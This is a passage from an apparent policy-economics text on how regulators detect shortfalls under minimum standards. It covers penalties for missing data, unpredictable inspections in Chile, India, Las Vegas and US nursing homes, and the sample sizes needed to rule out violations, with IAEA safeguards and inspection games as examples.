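When an air quality agency has no reading to report, it should enter a code that explains why. The EPA has 143 active codes for missing or questionable data and leaves agencies to interpret them. It audits each agency every three years but reviews little of the data in detail. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, it picked about 20 data points for detailed review. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimates that this agency would enter 446,004 data points for fine particles alone over three years,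 including 2,964 codes for missing readings.

Even if the auditors had used all 20 of their checks on those codes, they would have examined fewer than one in 100 of them. The EPA Office of Inspector General found no improper use of the codes, but routine audits on this scale would be unlikely to uncover any. Auditors would learn more by checking missing readings from days when nearby monitors recorded heavy pollution.

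### Making a missing reading expensive

Mu and colleagues set out the general problem in a simple model. A party that reports a bad day pays the fine for the violation plus the cost of taking the reading. If it leaves the day out, it pays the penalty for missing data. It will therefore report every day only if

penalty for the first missing reading ≥ cost of a reading + fine for the last violation.

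For example, if a reading costs $50 and one more violation brings a fine of $1,000, the penalty for the first missing reading has to be at least $1,050. A rule that forgives the first 25 percent of missing readings sets that penalty at zero.

American power plants face a much stricter rule under the Acid Rain Program, which requires them to hold tradeable allowances for their emissions and to measure those emissions continuously. According to Mu and colleagues, if a plant records fewer than 90 percent of its hourly sulphur dioxide readings, the regulator fills in each missing hour with the highest value from the previous 720 hours.

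Suppose a plant emits one tonne an hour for 85 hours and three tonnes an hour for the other 15, for a total of 130 tonnes. Its highest reading over the previous 720 hours was four tonnes. The plant can leave its monitor on or switch it off for the 15 dirty hours.

| What the plant and the regulator do | Tonnes that need allowances |
|---|---|
| The monitor runs for all 100 hours | 130 |
| The plant hides the dirty hours, and the regulator assumes they were like the rest | 100 |
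| The plant hides the dirty hours, and the regulator estimates them correctly | 130 |
| The plant hides the dirty hours, and the regulator counts each as four tonnes | 145 |

Switching off the monitor reduces the allowances the plant needs by 30 tonnes if the regulator ignores missing hours, but increases them by 15 tonnes under the substitution rule. Mu and colleagues note that people credit this rule for the programme's near-perfect compliance, although a compliance record can't by itself show which rule produced it.

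A regulator that copies this rule would be safer setting the high value at the most the plant could physically emit than at the highest value on its record. If the plant hid every dirty hour for long enough, the highest value on its record would fall to one tonne, and it would again benefit from hiding them.

For a service such as nursing, fewer hours are worse, so the regulator should count a blank day as zero hours. A home with four hours of nurse cover on Sunday would then do better to report the four hours than to leave the day blank. The drawback is that a fully staffed home that couldn't report because its computer broke would appear to have had no nurse. The regulator could let the home correct the record with evidence that is hard to fabricate afterwards, such as bank records of wages.

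Filling in missing readings with a good estimate would avoid punishing genuine breakdowns. Mu and colleagues tested an estimate that averages readings from other monitors within 20 miles, giving the closest the most weight. It explained 81 percent of the variation in actual fine-particle readings but could fill in only 39 percent of the missing ones, because many monitors have no other monitor close enough. An estimate also removes the gain from hiding a bad day but adds no penalty for hiding it. Mu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators use such estimates partly to decide where to investigate.

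The EPA can already substitute the highest reported values at some sites that miss the 75 percent target. But an agency that skips its ten worst days and reports the other 80 still meets the target, so the substitution doesn't apply.

### Items that no third party reports

If a regulator verifies one item, the allocator may shift its shortfalls or false claims to another. Tax returns are useful for studying this because tax authorities receive some figures from third parties, such as employers, and others only from the taxpayer.

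Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. A randomly chosen half had their returns thoroughly audited, and the rest were not audited. The following year, randomly chosen taxpayers from both groups received letters threatening an audit.

The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* found that Danish taxpayers evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported, but on 37 percent of the income that they reported themselves. Total evasion was low because third parties reported 95 percent of all income. These rates imply that Danes evaded tax on about two of every 100 kroner of income, and that nearly nine-tenths of this evasion was on the five kroner that no third party reported.

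According to the NBER's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), tax evasion is low mainly because third-party reports make cheating difficult, and less because taxpayers are reluctant to cheat. People with a lot of self-reported income may differ from employees in other ways, so the random audits and letters provide stronger evidence than a comparison of the two groups. Kleven and colleagues found that self-reported income rose after an audit. It also rose after the letters, and rose more when they gave a higher probability of an audit, as the penalty condition predicts.

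The Danish figures show weaker compliance where there are no third-party reports, but they don't show that third-party reporting pushed evasion from one kind of income to another. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) comes closer to showing such a shift. In Ecuador, firms raised the costs they claimed when the tax authority verified their revenue. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 60, so its true profit is 40. It declares revenue of 80 and pays tax on a profit of 20. If the authority then proves that revenue was 100, the firm can declare costs of 80 and still pay tax on 20.

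### From tax returns to welfare floors

The same arithmetic applies to any minimum standard that depends on two figures when the regulator verifies only one. Suppose a home must provide as much nursing as its residents need. They need 4.0 hours a day each, but the home provides 3.4. The regulator checks the hours provided against payroll records, so the home can't claim 4.0. But if the home assesses its residents' needs itself, it can record that they need only 3.4 hours, which hides the 0.6-hour shortfall.

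Verifying staff hours also leaves other measures of care open to exaggeration. Grabowski told McKnight's that CMS rarely audits the quality measures that homes report, such as rates of pressure ulcers and pain. A home that can no longer inflate its staffing could exaggerate those measures instead. Nobody has shown that homes did this after the switch to payroll data, but regulators should look for it whenever they start to verify a new item.

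Under a minimum welfare standard, providers can shift care as well as figures. The firms in Ecuador changed what they claimed, but a nursing home could actually provide the verified nurse hours and pay for them by cutting meals or activities. This is displacement if those services also have minimum standards. To detect it, the regulator needs to measure the unverified services before and after tightening the check.

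A third party's reports are most reliable when it doesn't benefit from the same false report as the party being checked. An employer that reports wages to the tax authority usually has no reason to understate them, because wages reduce its taxable profit. The Gujarat auditors were outsiders, but they shared the plant's interest in a clean report. For a minimum welfare standard, the natural third party is often the recipient, who wants the service and knows whether it arrived. But some recipients are too ill or too young to report, and others may be afraid to complain about a provider they depend on.

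Missed violations are also easier to remedy or tolerate in taxation than under a minimum welfare standard. A tax authority can collect unpaid tax years later, but nobody can go back and help a resident who spent last Sunday in bed without care. A tax authority might accept losing 2 percent of income to evasion, but an agency that leaves 2 percent of its 10,000 recipients with nothing has failed 200 people.

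Relatives sometimes report on staffing themselves. Stan Hugo, a retired teacher whose wife lived in a nursing home in Ithaca, New York, told KFF Health News that on each visit he counted the aides he saw, photographed the official staffing log in the lobby and compared the two. One Sunday he counted two aides for 40 residents, half the average Medicare listed for the home. The home said it had enough staff but found weekends difficult because employees were guaranteed every other weekend off.

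Hugo and other relatives had formed a council to press for improvements. He agreed that the home had since added weekday daytime staff, but said there were still too few at night and at weekends. He also worried about residents who had no visitors. A home that responds only to what relatives see could improve care only for residents with visitors, so a regulator needs some other source of information about the rest.

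## Predictable and unpredictable inspections compared

A nursing home can learn an inspector's habits, just as it learns when residents' relatives visit. Regulators can make this harder by varying when and where they check. This usually costs more because inspectors have to stay on call, and the shortfalls might only move elsewhere. Researchers have tested unpredictable checks in fish markets, on roads and in restaurants, and a 2026 study estimates their benefits and drawbacks in nursing homes.

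### A ban on selling hake in Chile

Every September, Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and popular fish that reproduces that month. The fishing villages are too scattered to police easily, so in 2015 the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, concentrated on the outdoor markets where vendors sell the fish. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with Sernapesca to run these inspections as an experiment, which they describe in *Slippery Fish* (2022).

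The ban creates the same problem for inspectors as a welfare floor. Each stall on each day is a case, and the vendor decides whether it complies. The same group of vendors might set up in one neighbourhood on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays, a rotation known as a circuit. If inspectors always go to the Wednesday market, a vendor can sell hake on Fridays.

### How vendors learn about inspections

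The penalty condition in earlier sections takes the allocator's estimate of the checking probability as fixed. In the model of Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, vendors revise it as they gain experience. Suppose a vendor's first guess carries as much weight as having seen *a* visits in *n* days. After *Y* visits in another *t* days, the vendor's estimate is

(a + Y) / (n + t).

For example, a vendor who starts with a guess of one visit in 20 days and then sees three visits in ten days will estimate the daily chance of a visit at 4/30, or about 13 percent.

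Vendors also learn how inspectors work. If inspectors never open the cooler at the back of the stall, vendors will discover that they can safely keep hake there. Let g be the gain from selling hake, F the fine, p the estimated chance of a visit, c the cost of hiding the fish, and q the chance that hiding it defeats an inspection. On average, a vendor makes g − pF by selling hake openly and g − pF(1 − q) − c by hiding it.

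Suppose the gain is $20 and the fine is $200. At a 13 percent chance of a visit, selling openly loses the vendor about $7 a day, so a vendor who knows no tricks will stop. But if the three visits have taught the vendor to escape 60 percent of fines at a cost of $5 a day, selling from hiding makes about $4 a day, and the vendor goes back to selling hake.

Each visit therefore raises the vendor's estimate of the risk, but the vendor also learns from it how to avoid a fine. In simulations of the model, frequent visits cut sales faster at first, then do worse than infrequent ones for a while because vendors learn to hide fish sooner. Eventually vendors have nothing left to learn, and frequent visits do better again. How long this takes depends on the learning speed assumed in the model.

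In the model, whether unpredictable visits work better depends on how many visits Sernapesca can make. With the numbers above, an experienced vendor stops selling in a market only if the chance of a visit there exceeds (g − c) / (F(1 − q)), or about 19 percent. Suppose a circuit has two markets and Sernapesca can make enough visits for the probabilities to add up to 40 percent. A 20 percent chance in each market stops sales in both, whereas always going to the same market stops sales only there. If the probabilities can add up to only 30 percent, an even split gives 15 percent in each market and sales continue in both, so Sernapesca should concentrate on one market, as in the crackdown model discussed earlier. If vendors did not hide fish, a chance just over 10 percent in each market would be enough, so hiding nearly doubles the number of visits Sernapesca needs.

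### What the inspections achieved

The experiment covered 106 circuits in Chile's five central regions, excluding the city of Santiago. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. Inspectors were to visit 39 of the 83 at the same times every week and the other 44 on days that varied from week to week. Separately, some circuits were to get one visit a week and others two. The inspectors did not know about the experiment and followed the schedule.

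To find out what vendors did when no inspector was watching, 29 trained shoppers posed as customers and tried to buy hake on about 900 visits to stalls during the month. Most of the shoppers were women between 40 and 50, like the typical customer. They asked for hake even if none was on display. The vendors did not know about the visits, so they could not time their sales to avoid them.

| Planned inspections | Effect on the share of stalls with hake for sale | p-value for the difference |
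|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable days | Down 19.2 percentage points | 0.036 |
| Predictable days | Down 6.0 points | |
| One visit a week | Down 16.2 points | 0.28 |
| Two visits a week | Down 7.0 points | |

These falls are in addition to a 36-point drop in markets that had neither inspections nor the information campaign described below. The effect of predictable inspections was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If predictability made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 19.2 and 6.0 less than 4 percent of the time.

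Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that more frequent visits backfired, but the evidence for this is weak. A gap as large as the one between one and two visits a week would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time if visit frequency made no difference. The data are compatible with two visits being much worse than one or somewhat better, but they are evidence against two visits being much better.

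Inspectors also made fewer visits than planned. Circuits assigned to inspections got an average of 2.5 in the month, and 31 percent got none. Circuits with unpredictable inspections got slightly more visits than those with predictable ones, about 2.7 against 2.4, but the difference seems too small to explain the result.

Vendors learned to hide fish. In markets with inspections but no information campaign, the share of stalls with fresh hake on display fell by 17.8 points. The share with hake in any form fell by 13.0 points, which was not statistically significant. Some vendors kept hake out of sight, and others put it on ice and claimed it dated from August, before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were doing one or the other. Sernapesca's inspectors recorded illegal hake at 11 percent of the stalls they checked, about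 a third of the rate the shoppers found. If Sernapesca had relied on its own records, it would have thought compliance was much better than it was.

### Whether sales moved to other markets

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that predictable inspections did so little because vendors kept selling hake in the markets that inspectors ignored. Their evidence comes from comparisons that were not randomised, since Sernapesca chose which market in a circuit to visit, partly for convenience.

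For a given total number of visits, each additional market that inspectors covered was associated with a further 9-point fall in hake sales in the second half of the month. Comparisons within circuits are harder to interpret. In the first half of the month, hake was 25 points less common on unvisited weekdays than on visited ones, perhaps because inspectors went where vendors were selling it. By the second half, the gap had narrowed by 19 points, an estimate just short of conventional significance, leaving the two kinds of day roughly level.

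Availability fell by 31 points overall between the two halves, so sales on unvisited days seem to have fallen less rather than risen. These comparisons therefore don't establish displacement.

The researchers also checked whether hake sales had moved to uninspected circuits that were close to an inspected one, had vendors who knew an inspected vendor, or bought from the same fishing villages. If anything, hake was scarcer there than in other uninspected circuits, although the estimates are imprecise. Fishermen who supplied at least one inspected circuit were 24 percentage points more likely to report earning less than in the previous September. They were answering from memory almost a year later, but their answers fit a fall in total sales better than a shift in where hake was sold.

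### Telling customers about the ban

Sernapesca also ran an information campaign in randomly chosen areas, with letters, posters and 80,000 flyers asking people to respect the ban. In markets with the campaign but no inspections, the share of stalls with hake for sale fell by 13.1 points, again just short of conventional significance. None of the vendors there hid hake or passed it off as frozen, presumably because they weren't being inspected.

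Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimate that the campaign cost $4.98 for each fish it saved, compared with $4.51 for unpredictable inspections and $13.11 for predictable ones. Unpredictable inspections cost about 10 percent more to run than predictable ones, but they saved enough additional fish to cost less per fish. The estimates are too rough to rank the campaign against unpredictable inspections. Chile's government chose to expand the campaign, which is simpler to run and doesn't need constant revision as vendors learn.

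The campaign reduced the gain from breaking the rule in every market used by the customers it reached, whether or not an inspector came. It depended on customers being able to refuse the fish. People who receive too little of a service can rarely refuse it, so a regulator enforcing a minimum welfare standard would have to reduce the gain from breaking the standard in some other way.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

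In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) tested a similar choice with police in Rajasthan, India. Some police stations always held their sobriety checkpoints in the best location, while others rotated them among three. The researchers also varied the intensity of the crackdown at random. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either.

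Rotating checkpoints probably did better because drivers learned to avoid fixed ones. Banerjee and colleagues report clear evidence that drivers learned and responded strategically. If drivers had ignored where the police were, the fixed checkpoints should have done better, since they were always in the best place, while rotation sent officers to less promising roads much of the time.

Accidents are a good outcome to measure because they happen on roads with and without checkpoints. If rotating the checkpoints had only moved drunk drivers to other roads, accidents would probably not have fallen. A count of drunk drivers at the checkpoints would be weaker evidence of a fall in total harm than the Rajasthan results, because that count also falls when drivers take another route.

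People take time to learn where checks happen, which is an argument for some concentration. In a very short crackdown, the police could go to the worst road and finish before drivers had worked out where they were. Banerjee and colleagues model drivers as gamblers who learn which of several slot machines pays best by trying them, and use the model to work out which policy suits different conditions. A regulator could likewise start with the most suspect homes and spread its inspections more widely once managers begin to notice the pattern. When a minimum standard is permanent, allocators have plenty of time to notice where inspections are concentrated.

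### Restaurants with a few minutes' warning

An unpredictable inspection stops being a surprise once the inspector arrives. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, studied how much this matters in Las Vegas, where health inspectors commonly check several restaurants in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall in one visit. The first restaurant has almost no warning, but the others may hear that an inspector is in the building.

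Makofske compared each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later, using 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants between 2014 and 2020. Inspectors give demerits for violations, with the most for "critical" ones, which relate directly to illness or injury. When restaurants were inspected first, they received 21 percent more demerits (about 1.2 more, on an average of 5.7) and 31 percent more citations for critical violations.

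Inspectors decide the order, so they might start with whichever restaurant looks worst that day. They might also get tired and miss more violations later in the visit. Makofske tested both explanations and found little support for either. The effect was concentrated in violations that staff can fix quickly, as one would expect if restaurants used the warning to clean up. A tired inspector would presumably overlook other violations too.

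The study shows that a short warning lets restaurants hide violations from inspectors, but not that surprise inspections make restaurants cleaner the rest of the time. A restaurant that can't clean up at the last minute does have more reason to stay clean. For a welfare floor, the effect of a warning depends largely on how fast an allocator can correct a shortfall. A nursing home can add staff for an inspection, as Chen and Dillender found, but it can't reverse months of poor nutrition in an afternoon, so an inspector can learn more from a resident's weight than from the number of aides on duty.

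Warnings can also lead a regulator to punish the wrong places. Suppose two equally dirty restaurants share a casino and the inspector always starts with the one nearest the door. That restaurant will build up a worse record because only the other one is warned, and it will be inspected even more often if the regulator targets restaurants with bad records. Makofske suggests sending several inspectors together to start at the same time. This already happens occasionally in Las Vegas, and it need not take more inspector hours in total.

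### The case for a regular schedule

Regulators and the public also learn from inspections how good a provider is, but this information goes out of date, and irregular timing makes it older on average. Suppose a regulator inspects a home twice in two years. If the inspections are 52 weeks apart, the latest report is on average 26 weeks old. If the gaps are 26 and 78 weeks, the average age rises to 32.5 weeks, because the home spends most of the period in the longer gap.

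Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model the conflict between incentives and information. If a regulator cares only about maintaining a firm's effort, an inspection should be equally likely at every moment, because the firm would slacken whenever the chance fell. A regulator that also values up-to-date information may do better with reviews at fixed times, or with a mix of fixed and random timing.

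Regular timing can sometimes be better for incentives too. In *Should the timing of inspections be predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) model someone working on a long project that could end in a breakthrough or a breakdown. They find that periodic inspections are best if effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Most welfare floors are meant to prevent harm, such as an untreated infection or a missed meal, so this result seems to favour random timing for them. However, the model is stylised and has a single agent, who has no other cases to take resources from.

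### What irregular timing would do in nursing homes

How much information a regulator would lose, and how much compliance it would gain, depends on the setting. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, estimate both for American nursing homes. Federal law allows at most 15 months between a home's unannounced inspections, and 74 percent take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. A manager can't know the exact date but can be fairly sure that a routine inspection won't come as early as week 30, for example.

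Gandhi and colleagues combined daily staffing with measures such as the use of antipsychotic drugs into a single index of effort. The index stayed somewhat high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to see whether the home had corrected its violations. It then stayed low until the next inspection drew near, when it rose. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same pattern. Homes in states with shorter gaps between inspections increased their effort sooner, which suggests they were responding to the risk of inspection.

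Patients' health on admission barely changed over the inspection cycle, so selective admissions probably don't explain the pattern in survival. An increase of one standard deviation in effort was associated with 5.4 percent lower mortality, but effort usually varied by much less than one standard deviation between inspections.

Homes responded strongly when the risk of inspection rose from almost nothing to a modest level, and less to each further increase, so spreading the risk evenly could raise average effort. Suppose a home's effort score is 0 when the weekly chance of inspection is zero, 8 when it is 2 percent and 12 when it is 4 percent. If the chance is zero for half the year and 4 percent for the other half, the average score is 6. With a constant chance of 2 percent, it is 8.

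Gandhi and colleagues used a model based on these patterns to simulate other schedules with the same number of inspections.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Same week of every cycle | 771 | 56.3 percent |
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3 percent |
| Equal chance every week | 978 | 54.8 percent |

The information figure is the share of uncertainty about a home's quality that the regulator has eliminated in an average week. Making inspections equally likely every week would save another 92 lives a year, an increase of about 10 percent, but reduce information by 1.5 percentage points. Doing 10 percent more inspections with the current timing would save a similar number of additional lives. The information loss is small partly because nearly half of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences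 between homes, which the model assumes the regulator already knows. The rest changes so quickly that, even under the current schedule, regulators have little up-to-date knowledge of it by the middle of a cycle.

No state has tried this, so the 92 lives are a prediction. The simulation also assumes that managers fully understand the new schedule. They might take years to learn that the quiet months are no longer safe from inspection, whereas vendors in Chile could learn from several visits within a month.

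The legal limit of 15 months between inspections is also an obstacle. If a home has a 1 in 53 chance of inspection every week, about 29 percent of the gaps between inspections will be longer than 15 months (65 weeks), and about 14 percent will be longer than two years. The average loss of information is small, but it would fall mostly on residents of the homes that go longest without an inspection. A regulator could keep the 15-month limit and make inspections equally likely in every week before it. Homes that reached the last few weeks would know that an inspection was close, but fewer homes would have long periods in which they felt safe.

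Saving more lives also does not always bring more homes up to a minimum standard. Suppose the minimum score in the example above is 10. If the risk of inspection is concentrated in half the year, the home meets the minimum for half the year. If the risk is spread evenly, the home always scores 8 and never meets the minimum. If the minimum is 7, spreading the risk evenly means the home meets it all year instead of for half the year. Unpredictable inspections improve compliance only if the steady level of effort they produce is high enough to meet the minimum.

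### When everyone knows that a check is coming

If a regulator can check every case, allocators have no pattern to exploit. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested this in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally examined about 4 percent of such projects. Officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited.

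Olken measured theft independently by having engineers dig samples from the finished roads and estimate what each road should have cost. By this measure, about 28 percent of reported spending was missing in villages without the guaranteed audit, compared with about 19 percent in villages with it. Raising the chance of an audit from 4 to 100 percent therefore eliminated less than a third of the missing money.

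The officials were certain to be audited, but much less likely to be caught and punished. An auditor may accept false receipts, and a finding may not lead to a penalty. If an audit leads to punishment for only one theft in ten, a certain audit deters theft no more than a 10 percent chance of an audit that always leads to punishment.

Olken also found that villages that were certain to be audited gave more of the paid work on the road to relatives of project officials. The monitoring covered every village in this group but not every kind of conduct, and officials may have turned to favours that auditors were less likely to question.

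The announced audits had one advantage, which was that an engineer can measure a road months later and officials can't put the missing gravel back for a single day. A fully predictable check can still work if a shortfall leaves lasting evidence. Surprise matters most for shortfalls that leave much less evidence, such as a missed bath or an unstaffed Sunday shift.

### When shortfalls fall and when they only move

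Unpredictable checks are most likely to reduce total shortfalls under the following conditions:

- The regulator has enough checks to make the expected penalty larger than the gain in every case.
- The allocator can't correct or hide a shortfall once the inspector arrives, as restaurants in Las Vegas and fish vendors in Chile could.
- Inspectors examine everything the floor covers.
- The allocator can comply without taking from other people who are owed the same minimum, as a vendor can by not selling hake.

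If the last condition fails, unpredictable checks can only move shortfalls around. The nursing home in the first section needs 56 nurse-hours a week but can get only 48, and it left its weekends short because inspectors came on weekdays. Suppose inspectors now come on one random day a week and fine the home if that day falls below eight hours. The home is still eight hours short, however it arranges the rota. Spreading the shortage evenly would mean a fine every week, so the manager does best to put all of it on one day. Residents then have eight hours of cover on six days and no registered nurse on the seventh.

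If the home could hire someone for the missing shift at a cost of $320, a fine of more than $2,240 would make hiring worthwhile, since the chance of an inspection on the short day is one in seven. If nobody is available to hire, no fine will help. Random inspections would still find the empty shift about once every seven weeks, whereas weekday inspections would never have found the weekend shortage.

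## What a clean sample proves

Suppose a regulator picks 200 of an agency's 1,000 recipients at random and finds that all 200 meet the minimum standard. Suppose also that the regulator picked from a complete list of recipients, that the checks were accurate, and that the agency couldn't predict who would be picked. Some of the 800 unchecked people could still be below the standard, but the more people there are below it, the less likely it is that a random sample would have missed them all.

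### The chance of finding a violation

Let N be the number of cases, d the number below the floor (the violations) and n the number the regulator checks. The sample is clean only if all n cases come from the N − d that meet the floor. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. It is easier to calculate by following the violations one at a time. With 200 checks among 1,000 people, the first violation escapes with probability 800/1,000. If it does, the second escapes with probability 799/999, and so on. For ten violations, the ten fractions multiply to about 0.11, so the regulator finds at least one about 89 percent of the time.

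| Recipients below the floor, out of 1,000 | Chance that 200 random checks find at least one | Random checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 950 |
| 2 | 36 percent | 777 |
| 5 | 67 percent | 450 |
| 10 | 89 percent | 258 |
| 50 | Over 99.9 percent | 57 |

A floor is met only if every case meets it, so the first row matters most. One violation in the sample shows that the floor isn't met, but the regulator would have to check 950 people to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single person below it. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) similarly warns plant inspectors that sampling a shipment can show that a pest is rarer than some level, but never that it is absent.

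### What 299 clean cases rule out

If the population is much larger than the sample, the chance of finding at least one violation is approximately

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

where q is the share of cases below the floor. If q is 1 percent, 299 random checks will all miss with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5 percent. A clean sample of 299 therefore rules out a violation rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the equivalent numbers for other rates: 29 clean trials for 10 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent.

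"95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were 1 percent or more, a sample of this size would come back clean at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 1 percent, because that chance also depends on what the regulator had reason to believe beforehand. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) treats a clean result as a number that multiplies the prior odds. Suppose the agency either serves everyone or leaves out 1 percent. The clean sample multiplies the odds that it leaves people out by about 0.05. A regulator who began at even odds should now think there is about a 5 percent chance that it leaves people out. One who began 90 percent sure that it did, perhaps because of complaints, should still think the chance is 31 percent.

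A clean sample is also weak evidence against lower rates. If 500 of 100,000 recipients (0.5 percent) were below the floor, a sample of 299 checks would still come back clean 22 percent of the time. Kaur used the same kind of calculation to assess eight sets of safety tests for AI models, and found them large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare ones.

The figure of 299 is the same for a town and a country, which makes it attractive for large programmes, but 1 percent is 100 people among 10,000 recipients and 100,000 among 10 million. To hold the number of people below the floor to the same limit in programmes of any size, a regulator has to check a roughly constant share of recipients. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of ten violations, it has to check 258 people out of 1,000, or about 25,900 out of 100,000.

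### When 300 checks count as ten

These formulas assume that each check is a separate random draw. Suppose an inspector picks ten nursing homes at random, checks 30 residents in each and finds all 300 well cared for. If each home either looks after all its residents or neglects them all, the inspector has learned about only ten homes, and ten clean homes are compatible with up to 26 percent of homes failing. If neglect is scattered within homes, the inspector has learned much more from the 300 checks. A regulator that doesn't know which is true should use the number of homes as the sample size.

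*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, cautiously bases its safety claim on 20 components with no failures, which gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent on the failure rate. Counting the 54 clean combinations of component and operating condition instead would have lowered that limit to 5.4 percent.

A published failure rate of 0 percent means little unless the reader knows what the publisher counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from AI developers. One developer counted repeated attempts at a single task, and another counted separate tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither count can be used directly as n in the formula.

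### Cases the sample could not reach

Real sampling frames omit some people and places, as an earlier section described. If all ten violations among the 1,000 recipients are outside the frame, a random sample drawn from it will miss them all, even if it includes more than 200 recipients.

Gaps in coverage also weaken the claim that a clean sample supports. Suppose the regulator cannot sample 5 percent of cases, and all 299 cases it samples from the rest are clean. At most 1 percent of the cases it could reach are below the floor, which is 0.95 percent of all cases. The other 5 percent could all be below it, so the regulator can claim only that at most 5.95 percent of all cases are below the floor.

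| Share of cases that the regulator cannot sample | Upper limit after 299 clean checks | Upper limit after 2,995 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 percent | 1.99 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 5 percent | 5.95 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 20 percent | 20.8 percent | 20.1 percent |

Ten times as many checks hardly help if 5 percent of cases are out of reach. It is much better to find a way into the missing group. If the regulator can reach it and finds 59 clean cases there, at most 5 percent of that group is below the floor. The limit for the whole population falls from 5.95 to 1.2 percent. (The confidence also falls, to at least 90 percent, because both limits have to hold at once.)

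Inspectors can create the same gap after drawing the sample. If they can't get into 15 of the 299 sampled homes and substitute 15 they can enter, they have excluded about 5 percent of homes, which are probably worse than average. The safe course is to keep trying the original 15 and to report any that remain unchecked.

### How nuclear inspectors plan their samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to assume that somebody may be trying to defeat its sample. Its inspectors verify that states have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. They begin with the amount of material that would matter and work out the smallest number of containers, d, that a state would have to empty to obtain it. They also choose β, the chance they will accept of missing the diversion. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA then gives the sample size as

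n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)),

rounded up. Each emptied container escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᵈ. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

With 1,000 containers, d = 10 and β = 0.05, the inspectors need to check 259. The exact hypergeometric calculation gives 258. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method saves at most three checks in any case relevant to safeguards. The IAEA often accepts a larger chance of missing a diversion, commonly aiming for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 percent. In this example, those take 23, 67 and 206 checks.

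A technical manual from the IAEA (1982) gives an example with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kilograms of uranium. A state would have to empty 75 of them to divert 1,500 kilograms, and checking 470 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one emptied container. Checking fewer than 4 percent of the containers is enough because a state would have to empty so many to divert an amount that matters.

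A welfare regulator rarely has that advantage. Even one person below the floor is a violation, so d is strictly 1, and the formula gives 950 checks for a population of 1,000. A regulator that can't check that many people has to choose a larger d, and should disclose how many people below the floor its sample could easily miss.

A random sample has the same chance of finding a diversion whichever containers the state empties, but the state can still choose how to divide the diversion among groups of containers. The manual tests three ways of taking the 1,500 kilograms from a plant with seven groups. In each case the inspectors have a 4.3 to 4.9 percent chance of missing the diversion, within the 5 percent they had accepted. Spreading the diversion over several groups makes inspectors less likely to find it in any one group, but gives them more groups in which to find it.

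This works only if the state can't refill a container after learning it's in the sample. At some plants, operators submit their records almost as soon as they do the work, and inspectors come at short notice on random dates. The IAEA can also inspect several facilities at the same time, so one can't lend material to another and have it counted twice. Nursing homes with a common owner could lend each other nurses in the same way. A welfare regulator should therefore collect the agency's records before drawing the sample, and then check the cases before anybody can correct them.

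### Why inspection games lead to random plans

An ordinary statistical test assumes that no one is manipulating the data to mislead the tester. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which the inspected party chooses whether and how to violate a rule, expecting the inspector to look for violations. Each side chooses its best response to the other.

In a simple version of the game, neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the inspector always checks, the other party complies, so checking costs money and finds nothing, and the inspector would rather stop. Once the inspector stops, the other party violates the rule, and the inspector wants to start again. The only stable outcome is for each side to act at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

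*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies this to public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the operator €1.50. The operator should check 5 percent of passengers, because a passenger without a ticket then pays €3 in fines per trip on average, the same as the fare. Passengers travel without a ticket 2.5 percent of the time, so the fines just cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that the city's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before being checked, so the checks were not truly random.

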